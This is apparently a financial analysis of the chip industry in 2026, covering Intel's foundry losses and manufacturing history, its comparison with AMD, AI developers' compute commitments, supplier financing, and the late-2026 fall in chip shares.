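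Intel has a growing business in custom chips. Its head of investor relations, John Pitzer, said on 1 December that it was selling more than $5 billion of them a year, up from an annual rate of $200 million when Lip-Bu Tan became chief executive in March 2025 (as Moadel reported). Broadcom sold more than three times $5 billion of AI chips in a single quarter. Most of Intel's custom chips have been for networking, including processors that take over network and storage work from a server's CPU.

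### Factories that cost more than they earn

Since 2024 Intel has reported its factories as a separate business, Intel Foundry, which charges Intel's own chip designers roughly what an outside foundry would. The results show whether Intel could make chips for others at a profit. So far it couldn't:

| Period | Foundry revenue | Operating loss | Loss per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $18.9 billion | $7.0 billion | 37 cents |
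| 2024 | $17.5 billion | $13.4 billion | 77 cents |
| 2025 | $17.8 billion | $10.3 billion | 58 cents |
| July to September 2026 | $6.7 billion | $1.9 billion | 28 cents |

The figure for the latest loss is from Hsiao (2026), *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss*. The 2024 loss included about $3 billion of write-downs, mostly on older equipment. Part of every year's loss also comes from spending on developing new processes and starting up new production lines, which could earn a return later.

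Almost all of the revenue is internal. In the third quarter, Intel subtracted $6.3 billion of sales between its own divisions (Martin, 2026, *Intel Hits 15-Year Data Center Growth Record*). That leaves roughly $0.4 billion from outside customers, less than 1% of TSMC's revenue in the same period.

Factories also require spending years before they produce anything. Intel's capital spending was about $75 billion from 2022 to 2024, more than its operations brought in, and the company suspended its dividend in 2024. Its spending on plant and equipment has since slowed, from $10.7 billion in the first half of 2025 to $7.6 billion in the first half of 2026 (Intel, 2026). Intel also paid $14.3 billion to the partners who had helped finance its factories, and it owed $50.5 billion at the end of June.

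The foundry loss greatly reduces Intel's profit. Intel made an operating profit of about $2.5 billion in the third quarter, a margin of 15.3%. If the foundry had broken even, operating profit would have been about $4.4 billion, well above AMD's $2.8 billion. But Intel can't simply close the factories and keep the rest of the business, because TSMC has no spare capacity for tens of millions more processors and would charge Intel a price that includes TSMC's own high margin.

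### The 10-nanometre delay

Intel led the industry in manufacturing until the mid-2010s. It lost that lead when its 10-nanometre process, planned for around 2016, was delayed. It shipped a token number of these chips in 2018 and useful quantities for laptops in 2019. Its first mainstream 10-nanometre server CPUs arrived in 2021.

A chip factory prints each layer of a chip by shining light through a patterned mask onto a coated wafer. Intel's machines used light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, which was too long to print the finest lines in one exposure, so its engineers split the pattern across several. Each exposure had to line up with the last to within a few nanometres, and every added step could ruin some chips.

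Intel made this harder by trying to fit about 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area as before while also changing some of the metals in the wiring. Machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, can print such lines in one exposure, but they were not ready for mass production when Intel settled on its design.

TSMC took smaller steps. In 2018 it began mass production of its 7-nanometre process, which had a similar density, and it introduced EUV a year later. AMD's 2019 EPYC chips used TSMC's process and had up to 64 cores, while Intel's mainstream server CPUs had up to 28. In July 2020 Intel announced that its next process was also about a year behind its internal target.

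This delay probably explains much of the market share Intel lost to AMD. It also helps explain the foundry losses, since Intel had to run costly equipment for processes that outside customers had little reason to choose.

### Where 18A and 14A stand

Intel's current advanced process, 18A, uses a new type of transistor whose gate surrounds the channel to control the current better. It also delivers power through the back of the chip, which leaves more room for signal wires on the front. Intel began volume production of 18A laptop chips in 2025 and launched Xeon 6+, its first server CPU on 18A, in the second quarter of 2026. According to the headline figure in Hsiao, Intel has cut the cost of making 18A chips by 40%.

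Intel is aiming 18A-P, an improved version of its 18A process, at outside customers. It is in risk production, meaning that early wafers are being made before the process is fully proven. Intel has also started using the newest generation of EUV machines for some laptop chips, after being cautious about adopting EUV in the 10-nanometre years.

Intel's next process, 14A, is still in development. *Intel’s Q3’26 financial results* (Blackwood, 2026) reports that Intel released version 0.9 of the 14A design kit in October 2026. The kit contains the rules and models customers need to design chips for the process, and 0.9 is usually the last version before the final one. Volume production is unlikely before 2028. In July 2025 Intel warned that it might stop developing 14A if it could not find a significant outside customer.

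Intel has narrowed the technical gap with TSMC, and it introduced power delivery through the back of the chip before TSMC did. It is harder to judge whether Intel can make 18A chips as cheaply and reliably as TSMC makes its own, because neither company publishes its yields. Most of the Xeons customers wanted in 2026 used older Intel processes in any case, and Intel is spending €5 billion to make more of them on one of these, Intel 3.

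### Intel and AMD side by side

Intel still had more revenue than AMD in the third quarter of 2026, but AMD was growing faster and sold more to data centres. The Intel figures are from Blackwood and Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026).

| July to September 2026 | Intel | AMD |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.5 billion | $13.4 billion |
| Growth in a year | 21% | 45% |
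| Data-centre revenue | $7.3 billion | $8.5 billion |
| Growth in a year | 78% | 97% |
| Gross margin | 43% | 56%, adjusted |
| Operating profit | About $2.5 billion | $2.8 billion |
| Revenue forecast for the next quarter | $15–16 billion | About $17 billion |
| Capital spending | $7.6 billion in the first half of 2026 | About $1 billion in all of 2025 |

AMD's gross margin leaves out some costs, but similar adjustments would add only about a percentage point to Intel's. If both forecasts are right, AMD will overtake Intel in quarterly revenue for the first time.

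In September, investors valued AMD much more highly than Intel even though the two companies' operating profits were not far apart. They expected AMD to grow faster, given its August forecast and large GPU orders.

Intel also depends more on personal computers than AMD does. PCs and related products brought in $8.1 billion, about half of Intel's revenue, and those sales fell 5%. PCs and gaming made up 28% of AMD's revenue. Mercury Research said that both companies' outlooks implied PC processor shipments would fall by more than 20% in the fourth quarter.

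### What drove the recovery in 2026

The strongest evidence points to CPUs as the source of Intel's recovery. Intel (2026) reported revenue of $52.9 billion for 2025, no more than the year before, and a small loss. By the second quarter of 2026, revenue was growing 25% a year and data-centre revenue 59%. AI agents had created a new market for Intel's server CPUs, because they use CPUs between calls to a model. In May, AMD raised its forecast of annual growth in the server CPU market until 2030 from 18% to more than 35%, and Intel's shares reached a record the next day, according to the Reuters report in The Standard. Intel has also reportedly signed ten long-term agreements to supply CPUs, including one with Google.

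Intel had already received money from three investors in 2025. Its chief financial officer, David Zinsner, said in a press release carried by Hartware that the money had given the company more room to operate.

| Investor | Agreement | Price per share | Number of shares | Value on 21 September 2026 | Value on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government | $8.9 billion, August 2025 | $20.47 | 433 million | $49 billion | $26 billion |
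| Nvidia | $5 billion, September 2025 | $23.28 | 215 million | $24 billion | $13 billion |
| SoftBank | $2 billion, August 2025 | $23 | 87 million | $10 billion | $5 billion |

The values assume that each investor receives and keeps all its shares. The government paid for its stake of nearly 10% with grants that Intel had already won but not yet received. It can buy another 5% at $20 a share if Intel gives up majority control of its foundry business. Nvidia agreed to develop products with Intel, including x86 CPUs that connect to Nvidia's GPUs through NVLink, but did not promise to have Intel make its GPUs.

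These deals made Intel less likely to run out of money, and the government's stake suggested that Washington would not let it fail. But investors knew about all three deals before 2026, so the investments themselves can't account for most of that year's rise.

The government's stake also distorts Intel's reported profit. A third party holds some of the shares in escrow and releases them to the government as Intel completes work on a programme to make secure chips for the US military. Until they are released, Intel counts them as a liability that grows when its share price rises. The rally therefore produced an accounting loss of $13.6 billion in the first half of 2026, which was most of Intel's net loss for that period. Intel lost $11.4 billion over the first nine months, according to Europa Press' *Intel se desploma hasta un 30% tras perder 11.441 millones de dólares* (2026), although its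 operating business was profitable in the second and third quarters.

Hopes for the foundry may have helped the shares too, but the evidence of actual customers is thin:

| Customer | Work | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US government | Secure chips for the military | Signed |
| Microsoft | A chip on 18A | Announced in 2024, with no volume published |
| Amazon | An AI networking chip on 18A | Announced in 2024, with no volume published |
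| Fortinet | A security processor that Intel will help design, package and make | Announced in 2026 |
| Apple | Entry-level Mac processors on 18A-P | Analyst's report, November 2025 |
| Tesla | AI chips, as a backup to its own factory project | Press report, December 2026; neither company has confirmed it |

Tan said in October that Intel was working with "a couple of highly strategic customers" but would not name them. Foundries often keep such contracts confidential, so the lack of an announcement doesn't prove that Intel has no large customer. Revenue from a new chip usually starts years after the customer commits. Even so, investors who bought Intel shares in September at prices that assumed the foundry would succeed were relying mostly on reports and on Tan's confidence.

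### The fall after the October results

On 29 October Intel forecast fourth-quarter revenue of $15–16 billion. Analysts had expected $17.1 billion, according to MarketWatch's *Why Intel's stock is sinking toward its worst day in decades* (2026), but Martin put their average estimate at $15.6 billion. Intel also forecast adjusted earnings of 25 cents a share, 19 cents below the average estimate. Zinsner expected the PC slump to last at least until the middle of 2027. An explosion at an Intel factory in Israel cut the forecast by another $300 million.

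The shares were down 29% the next morning, which cut about $140 billion from Intel's market value. Shareholders have sued the company over the fall, according to Euronews' *Shareholders sue Intel after its shares plunge nearly 29%* (2026). The high share price had depended on every part of Intel's recovery going well, so the shares fell sharply even though the shortfall came mainly from PCs and data-centre sales had just grown at their fastest rate in 15 years.

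### Is Intel undervalued?

Optimists argue that Intel's shares fell too far. Intel can sell every server CPU it makes, its foundry losses are shrinking, and TSMC cannot build enough advanced factories to meet its customers' needs. Intel is the only US company that both develops and mass-produces the most advanced processors in the United States, which could bring it orders from customers worried about Taiwan. According to Moadel, the average analyst price target on 2 December was $89.21, almost 50% above the share price.

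Jefferies analysts said Intel would probably keep losing market share throughout 2027, even if it announced foundry customers. Morgan Stanley still did not find the shares attractive after their price fell. It expected AMD, Nvidia and the Arm chips of Amazon and Google to grow faster than Intel in CPUs. Most of these rivals also need far less capital because they own no factories.

Limited supply supports the sceptics' case in the short term. Zinsner expected Intel's stock of server chips to be nearly gone by the first quarter of 2027 and new capacity to arrive only late that year. Until then, Intel has to rely largely on higher prices and better yields to increase its server sales, and AMD can keep taking customers that Intel can't supply. A large, binding foundry order would strengthen the optimists' case more than another good quarter for CPUs, because it would give the factories work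 that doesn't depend on Intel's own market share.

Intel's shares were at $59.70 at midday on 4 December, down 5.3% in a wider fall in chip shares, despite the report about Tesla (International Business Times' *Intel Stock Falls More Than 5% as Chip Sell-Off Erases Thursday Gains* (2026)). At that price Intel was worth $301 billion on its June share count and about $340 billion on the count implied in September, so its share price would have to roughly triple for the company to reach $1 trillion. Even at the analysts' average target, it would be worth about $450–510 billion.

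## How the companies depend on the same customers

Any large customer that Intel wins for its factories probably already pays the seven chipmakers worth at least $1 trillion. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta buy much of the equipment in AI data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic rent a large part of the computing capacity it provides and have begun to order chips of their own. Bad news about one of these six companies can hurt several chipmakers at once.

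On 8 October 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion, not the figure of about $70 billion that investors had been discussing. The figures differed because Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners and OpenAI doesn't, so investors had adjusted OpenAI's revenue upwards to compare the two. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) records that shares in Intel still fell 6% during the day, AMD and Broadcom 5% each and Nvidia 3%. The timing doesn't prove that the report caused the falls, but none of the four chipmakers had published anything that day that would explain them.

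### Capital spending by four cloud companies

The four largest hyperscalers raised their spending plans during 2026. These are the figures that Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, collected from their forecasts:

| Company | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | More than $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
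| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | More than $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

As of July, Microsoft planned to spend $175 billion. It later cut the figure because other companies delivered data-centre capacity late, so the cut is not a sign of weaker demand.

The four customers spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 22% more than in the second, and more than $515 billion in the first nine months. That leaves at most $205–225 billion for the fourth quarter, roughly the same as in the third. Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD all forecast faster growth for their next quarters. To meet those forecasts, they would need to sell more to other customers or take a larger share of the four customers' spending.

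This money pays for land, buildings and, at Amazon, warehouses, as well as chips. Nvidia's sales to all its hyperscale customers in the quarter to October were $60.1 billion, or 29% of what these four spent in the third quarter. The four must have bought somewhat less than $60.1 billion, because Nvidia's hyperscale group includes other companies.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to pay

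OpenAI and Anthropic account for about 89% of the $1.57 trillion of signed computing contracts tallied in AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). OpenAI has $730.4 billion and Anthropic $671.5 billion. The tally counts contracts at face value, including amounts that are only upper limits.

About $300 billion of OpenAI's total is with Oracle and $250 billion is with Microsoft. Amazon's contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic come to $248 billion, and subtracting Anthropic's minimum leaves about $138 billion for OpenAI. OpenAI also raised the computing target it gave investors from $600 billion in February to $856 billion in July, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026).

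Anthropic's commitments are easier to examine because it had to describe them before selling shares to the public. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) sets out the terms in the October filing. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the higher Google minimum from November.

| Supplier | Amount | Main accelerators | How Anthropic could leave |
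|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion, until 2033 | TPUs | If Google seriously breaches the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion, until 2036 | Trainium | If Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion, until 2033 | Nvidia GPUs | As above, and for capacity Microsoft fails to deliver |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion, until 2029 | Nvidia GPUs | With 90 days' notice, after initial periods that end in early 2027 |

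Anthropic has also agreed to pay $125.2 billion in rent over five years for its own data centres, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

Anthropic's filing of 10 November listed a total of $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations (EconoTimes (2026), *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026. That is slightly more than the company's annualised revenue of $68 billion, based on third-quarter revenue of $17 billion (Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Another $381 billion falls due by the end of 2030, or about $117 billion a year. Anthropic spent 55% of its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. To keep to that share while paying $117 billion a year, it would need annual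 revenue of about $213 billion, roughly three times its current rate.

Anthropic's own customers have made no comparable promises, and Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that they can leave at any time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company plans around a pessimistic growth forecast that it expects to beat about nine times in ten. Anthropic also had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September.

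These contracts and the hyperscalers' capital spending overlap, so adding them together would count some money twice. When Microsoft buys Nvidia racks to serve Anthropic, the purchase counts as Microsoft's capital spending, and Anthropic's payments over the following years cover the cost.

### Where the money for one gigawatt goes

On Nvidia's results call in August 2025, Huang said that a gigawatt of AI data centre cost $50–60 billion and that about $35 billion of it went to Nvidia. The example below takes the middle of his range, $55 billion, and divides it with these assumptions:

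- A Vera Rubin rack draws 200 kilowatts, and cooling and other equipment add a quarter. One gigawatt then powers 4,000 racks, with 288,000 GPUs and 144,000 CPUs.
- All the memory costs $1.90 per gigabit, Counterpoint's average DRAM price for the third quarter of 2026. The 20.7 terabytes of HBM and 54 terabytes of ordinary DRAM in each rack then cost $1.14 million.
- A CPU costs $10,000, a little less than the list price of AMD's largest server CPUs in 2024.
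- Networking takes 16% of Nvidia's part, its share of the company's data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2025.

The custom version of the example uses $25 billion per gigawatt, the midpoint of Tan's estimate that Broadcom earns $20–30 billion. It assumes that this covers accelerators, HBM and networking, and that the buyer pays separately for the same amount of ordinary DRAM and the same number of CPUs.

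| Part | With Nvidia GPUs | Share | With custom accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators and the rest of the rack | $23.5 billion | 43% | $18.1 billion |
| Memory | $4.5 billion | 8% | $4.5 billion |
| CPUs | $1.4 billion | 3% | $1.4 billion |
| Networking | $5.6 billion | 10% | $5.6 billion |
| Buildings, power, cooling and other equipment | $20.0 billion | 36% | $20.0 billion |
| Total | $55.0 billion | 100% | $49.6 billion |

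The memory line is what the memory companies receive, and Nvidia's profit on that memory is in the first line. Huang gave his figures before DRAM prices rose. At the prices of a year earlier, the same memory would have cost about $1 billion, so a gigawatt may now cost a few billion dollars more than he said.

In this example custom accelerators save the buyer only 10%. At the top of Tan's range, $30 billion, they would save less than 1%. The first deal in Broadcom's financing programme, $35 billion for 1 gigawatt of equipment for Anthropic, suggests the top of the range is realistic. If custom chips halve the cost of running a model, as Tan claims, most of the saving must come from doing more work with the same power. For a company that can't get enough electricity, that may matter more than the price of the chips.

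### Who gains when a buyer chooses custom accelerators

The choice makes a much bigger difference to the suppliers than to the buyer:

| Company | Effect of switching one gigawatt from Nvidia GPUs to custom accelerators |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | Loses about $35 billion of revenue and $26 billion of gross profit |
| Broadcom | Gains about $25 billion of revenue and at most $17 billion of gross profit |
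| TSMC | Changes little, because it makes both kinds of chip |
| SK hynix, Samsung and Micron | Change little as a group, though orders may move between them |
| AMD and Intel | Can compete for about $1.4 billion of CPUs, which Nvidia would otherwise have supplied |

Broadcom gains from a custom chip only if it wins the work on it. If Google gives the work on a TPU to MediaTek, both Nvidia and Broadcom miss out. If the custom chip replaced AMD GPUs, AMD would lose much more than it gained on CPUs, since it expects to earn at least $10 billion from each gigawatt of its GPUs. A buyer with its own Arm CPUs, such as Google or Amazon, may also need few CPUs from AMD or Intel.

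### How much revenue comes from the largest customers

The companies report their largest customers in different ways and for different periods:

| Company | Period | Customers | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | August to October 2025 | Four largest direct customers | 61% |
| Nvidia | August to October 2026 | All hyperscale customers | 52% |
| Broadcom | May to July 2026 | Six buyers of custom accelerators | About 41% |
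| TSMC | 2024 | Largest customer, and second largest | 22% and 12% |
| SK hynix | January to June 2025 | One customer, almost certainly Nvidia | About 27% |
| Micron | Fiscal 2025 | Ten largest customers | About half |
| Samsung | 2024 | Five largest customers | About 14% |
| AMD | 2027, forecast | Buyers of its gigawatt-scale GPU systems | About a third |
| Intel | 2023 | Dell, Lenovo and HP | 40% |

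Nvidia's direct customers are often server makers such as Foxconn and Dell, which build machines for cloud companies. Its 61% therefore measures concentration among the companies that buy directly from Nvidia rather than among those that use its chips. The Broadcom figure is custom accelerators' share of AI revenue, 73%, multiplied by AI's share of total revenue. AMD's is based on the 3 gigawatts of GPUs it expects customers to install in 2027, at $10 billion per gigawatt, and its forecast of at least $94 billion in total revenue.

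TSMC's two largest customers in 2024 were almost certainly Apple and Nvidia, and Huang has since said Nvidia is now the largest. SK hynix probably depends less on Nvidia than it did in 2025, because ordinary DRAM has grown much faster than HBM. Samsung depends least on any one buyer because it also sells phones and appliances. Intel's three biggest customers mainly make personal computers, so a cut in AI spending would hurt it less directly.

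The table understates how much the companies depend on AI developers. Anthropic may not appear among TSMC's customers, but if it rents capacity from Microsoft, then Microsoft orders servers from Foxconn, which buys GPUs from Nvidia, which pays TSMC to make them.

### How a supplier's investment returns as sales

Some suppliers give their customers money to buy chips. A fairly simple example is the agreement that Nvidia, Microsoft and Anthropic announced in November 2025. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists the amounts.

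1. Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion. In return they receive shares.
2. Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business.
3. Microsoft buys Nvidia racks to provide that capacity.
4. Nvidia records the sale of the racks as revenue.

If half of the $30 billion ends up paying for Nvidia's equipment, Nvidia would receive $15 billion of revenue and, at a gross margin of 75%, earn about $11 billion of gross profit. That is more than its $10 billion investment, and it would still own the Anthropic shares. If Nvidia had cut its prices by $10 billion instead, its revenue and profit would have fallen by that amount. The investment reduces neither, because Nvidia records the shares as an asset.

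Whether the $10 billion created extra sales depends on what Anthropic would otherwise have done. If other investors would have supplied the money, Anthropic might have bought the same capacity anyway, and Nvidia would simply have invested in a growing company.

In September 2025, Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. The companies replaced that plan in February 2026 with a $30 billion purchase of OpenAI shares by Nvidia.

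Broadcom's financing for Anthropic is tied more directly to the equipment. Anthropic can pay rent on its chips with up to $42 billion of notes, which are promises to pay later. The notes carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt instead of collecting in cash (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). If the interest compounds once a year, $1 billion of rent becomes a debt of $1.54 billion after five years.

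Google and Amazon, which supply Anthropic with their own accelerators, have also offered it further financing, up to $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. Broadcom's notes bring the total to $77 billion, more than Anthropic's obligations for the next 12 months. But Google can defer some of its money if Anthropic misses revenue targets, so part of the support could be unavailable when Anthropic most needs it.

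AMD has promised OpenAI some of its shares and has also invested in TensorWave, a cloud company that uses AMD's GPUs. In November 2026 TensorWave agreed to supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of AMD capacity for six years (Dina (2026), in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*). At $10 billion or more per gigawatt, AMD would sell at least $4.6 billion of equipment for the deal. Oracle said the same month that it had secured the money to build capacity for OpenAI, and that some of the money came from its own suppliers, according to ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI* (2026).

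### Does supplier financing inflate demand?

Critics argue that chipmakers' sales look stronger than they are when the chipmakers help customers pay. Jim Chanos, an investor known for betting against companies, has compared Nvidia with Lucent, an American maker of telephone equipment. Around 2000, Lucent lent billions of dollars to young telecoms companies to buy its products. When many of those companies failed, Lucent lost the customers and the money it had lent them.

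Nvidia rejected the comparison in a November 2025 memo to analysts, saying that it did not rely on such financing for its sales, that its investments were small compared with its revenue, and that the companies it backed raised most of their money elsewhere. Its claim about size is mostly right. Even if it had invested the full $10 billion in Anthropic at once, that would equal less than 9% of its revenue in the October quarter of 2026.

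Anthropic also has real customers. Its quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year. As a share of revenue, its spending on computing fell from about 200% in the first half of 2025 to 55% a year later. Sales to its users could therefore have covered that spending in 2026, a point Lucent's weakest customers never reached.

The criticism applies more strongly to future orders. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to buy much more capacity than their present revenue can support, and supplier financing makes such contracts easier to sign. The larger order book then leads a chipmaker to commit to more wafers and memory. If the AI developers grow less than expected, the chipmaker could lose both sales and the money it provided as financing, as Lucent did.

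### The Bank of England's warning about AI borrowing

On 26 November 2026, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the British financial system, wrote that AI financing was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It thought this made stress in one part of the system more likely to spread to others (Bank of England, *Financial Stability Report*, 2026).

The Bank of England expected hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the previous year's amount, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That could pay for up to two-fifths of the capital spending that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have planned. Counting bonds from chipmakers and data-centre operators, the industry was borrowing more than the governments of some large advanced economies, including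 Britain's.

The Bank also put hyperscalers' potential exposure at slightly more than $4 trillion. The figure includes money already borrowed, but much of it is leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). Companies often make these arrangements through separate legal entities, so lenders can find it hard to tell who would have to pay if a project failed.

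The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure spending could pass $5 trillion in five years, with about half of the money coming from outside the companies. By November 2026 the Bank was describing links that already existed. It did not predict a crisis, and it judged that recent swings in AI shares had done little damage to other markets.

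The chipmakers could lose sales if lenders become more cautious. Orders that depend on Oracle, Anthropic and OpenAI would probably fall first, because these companies need outside money more than Amazon or Microsoft does.

### Which companies compete and which supply one another

Many of the chipmakers compete in one product and work together on another:

| Companies | Where they compete | Where one supplies or works with the other |
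|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD | GPUs, server CPUs and complete racks | – |
| SK hynix, Samsung and Micron | Memory | – |
| TSMC with Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom | – | TSMC makes their accelerators |
| Memory companies with Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom | – | The memory companies supply HBM |
| Nvidia and Broadcom | Accelerators and network chips | Broadcom's switches also connect clusters of Nvidia GPUs |
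| AMD and Broadcom | Accelerators | OpenAI runs AMD's CPUs with the accelerator it developed with Broadcom |
| AMD and Intel | CPUs for servers and PCs | They coordinate changes to the x86 instruction set |
| Nvidia and Intel | Server CPUs | Nvidia owns Intel shares, and they are developing CPUs together |
| TSMC and Intel | Manufacturing for other companies | TSMC makes some of Intel's chips |
| TSMC and Samsung | Manufacturing for other companies | TSMC mounts Samsung's HBM beside accelerators |

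OpenAI buys from or works with Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Samsung, so these four also compete for its spending.

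## What investors paid for the companies, and the fall of October and November 2026

On 21 September 2026, investors paid about 41 times AMD's expected profit for its shares but only about 16 times Nvidia's, although both companies sell GPUs to many of the same customers. An index of chip shares then lost a quarter of its value in two months, and AMD's market value fell well below $1 trillion.

### How to read a forward earnings multiple

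A company's forward earnings multiple is its market value divided by the profit analysts expect it to make over the next 12 months. KSL gave the multiples for AMD and Nvidia on the day AMD reached $1 trillion, and they show how much profit analysts expected:

expected profit = market value ÷ forward earnings multiple

AMD: $1,000 billion ÷ 41 = about $24 billion

Nvidia: $5,480 billion ÷ 16.3 = about $336 billion

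Analysts expected Nvidia to earn about 14 times as much as AMD, but investors valued Nvidia at only five and a half times as much. At Nvidia's multiple of expected earnings, AMD would have been worth about $400 billion.

Investors paid the other $600 billion for growth they expected after the next 12 months. To be worth $1 trillion at Nvidia's multiple, AMD would need to earn about $61 billion a year. It could do so in three years if profit grew 36% a year, but its shareholders would have gained nothing in the meantime. To give them a return of 10% a year, profit would have to grow by about 50% a year, to $82 billion, which is about a quarter of what analysts expected Nvidia to earn in the next 12 months. To earn $82 billion even before tax, AMD would need about $250 billion of revenue at the operating margin it forecasts for late 2026, or about $160 billion if its margin rose to 50%. AMD's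 forecast implies revenue of at least $94 billion in 2027.

The multiple of 41 was slightly below AMD's ten-year average of 44. This is weak evidence that the shares were reasonably priced, because AMD made very little money in some of those years, and a small profit produces a high multiple.

### What investors paid for current profits

Forward multiples depend on whose forecasts they use. A rougher measure that needs no forecast is each company's market value divided by four times its operating profit in a recent quarter. The table leaves out Samsung because its market value also reflects its phone and household appliance businesses.

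| Company | Market value on 21 September 2026 | Quarter used | Operating profit × 4 | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD | $1.00 trillion | July to September | $11 billion | 89 |
| Intel | $0.64 trillion | July to September | $10 billion | 64 |
| Broadcom | $1.73 trillion | May to July | $64 billion | 27 |
| TSMC | NT$66.8 trillion, 5 October | July to September | NT$3.5 trillion | 19 |
| Nvidia | $5.48 trillion | August to October | $310 billion | 18 |
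| Micron | $1.18 trillion | June to August | $175 billion | 7 |
| SK hynix | 1,365 trillion won | July to September | 333 trillion won | 4 |

TSMC's value is based on its record close in Taipei, reported in IT之家's *台积电股价收涨3%创历史新高* (2026). Its profit is calculated from the margins and earnings per share in 鉅亨網's *台積電 2330*. Operating profit is measured before tax, so all these multiples are lower than they would be on net profit. Most of the companies published the results after 21 September.

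SK hynix's and Micron's multiples were low because investors expected memory prices to fall. AMD's was high because they expected its profit to grow several times over. Intel's is harder to interpret because its foundry loss reduced its profit. Without that loss, its multiple would have been about 37.

SK hynix's low multiple did not protect its shareholders. Its share price fell 33% between 21 September and 4 December, a larger fall than AMD's had been by 1 December.

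### Chip shares from January to November

The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index tracks about 30 large chip companies whose shares trade in the United States. Most of the figures below are from Ehsan's *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). The index's level at the end of 2025 matches the Nasdaq data in EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop* (2026).

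| Date | Index at the close | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | 7,083 | – |
| 22 June 2026 | 14,635 | Record, up 107% for the year |
| 30 September | 12,629 | Partly recovered from a 20.6% fall in July |
| 30 October | 10,689 | Down 15.4% in October |
| 30 November | 9,439 | Down 11.7% in November |

The index had not fallen by more than 10% in two consecutive months since 2008. The two monthly falls sum to 27%, but the index lost 25% overall because the second fall started from a lower level.

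On 30 November the index was still 33% higher than at the start of the year, but 35% below its June record. Someone who bought at the peak needed a 55% rise to break even. AMD reached $1 trillion and set its own record three months after that peak, when chip shares as a group were already well below theirs.

### When AMD fell below $1 trillion

AMD's shares kept rising after 21 September and reached a high of $658.52. By late October the company was worth $926.5 billion. The table uses 1.64 billion shares, the number implied by the market value in *AMD Just Beat Nvidia by the Widest Margin Since 1999* (Ehsan, 2026). At that count, AMD is worth $1 trillion at about $610 a share.

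| Date | AMD share price | Market value |
|---|---|---|
| Record high | $658.52 | $1,080 billion |
| 5 November | $404.40 | $663 billion |
| 12 November | $585.30 | $960 billion |
| 13 November | $534.06 | $876 billion |
| 19 November | $489.19 | $802 billion |
| 1 December | $463.70 | $760 billion |

The closing price for 1 December is from 21世纪经济报道's *美股AI芯片板块普遍上涨，超威半导体涨8.40%* (2026).

AMD's market value rose by almost $300 billion between 5 and 12 November. Ehsan credits the company's record quarterly results for the first part of the rise, an 11% jump on 6 November. But AMD had published those results on 3 November, and the shares closed at $404.40 on 5 November, so either investors reacted late or something else caused the jump. Later in that period, AMD won an order from Google's cloud business, Goldman Sachs put it on a list of preferred chip shares, and Nvidia's chief executive resigned.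 AMD's shares fell 8.75% on 13 November.

### November by company

Chipmakers' shares fell by very different amounts in November. Nvidia's fell 25.5% to $152.55, in their worst month since April 2022. Marvell, which competes with Broadcom in custom AI chips, fell 26.2%, while Broadcom fell only 0.6%. AMD was worth about $700 billion at the end of the month, roughly a quarter less than in late October.

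SK hynix had already lost about a third of its value by early November. Its shares closed at 1.87 million won on 21 September and about 1.26 million on 5 November. The November price is calculated from the fall reported by 강 (2026) in *6% 급락 맞은 '코스피' 5000선 턱걸이 마감*. The shares dropped to 1.03 million won on 25 November but were back at 1.25 million by 4 December, almost the same price as a month earlier.

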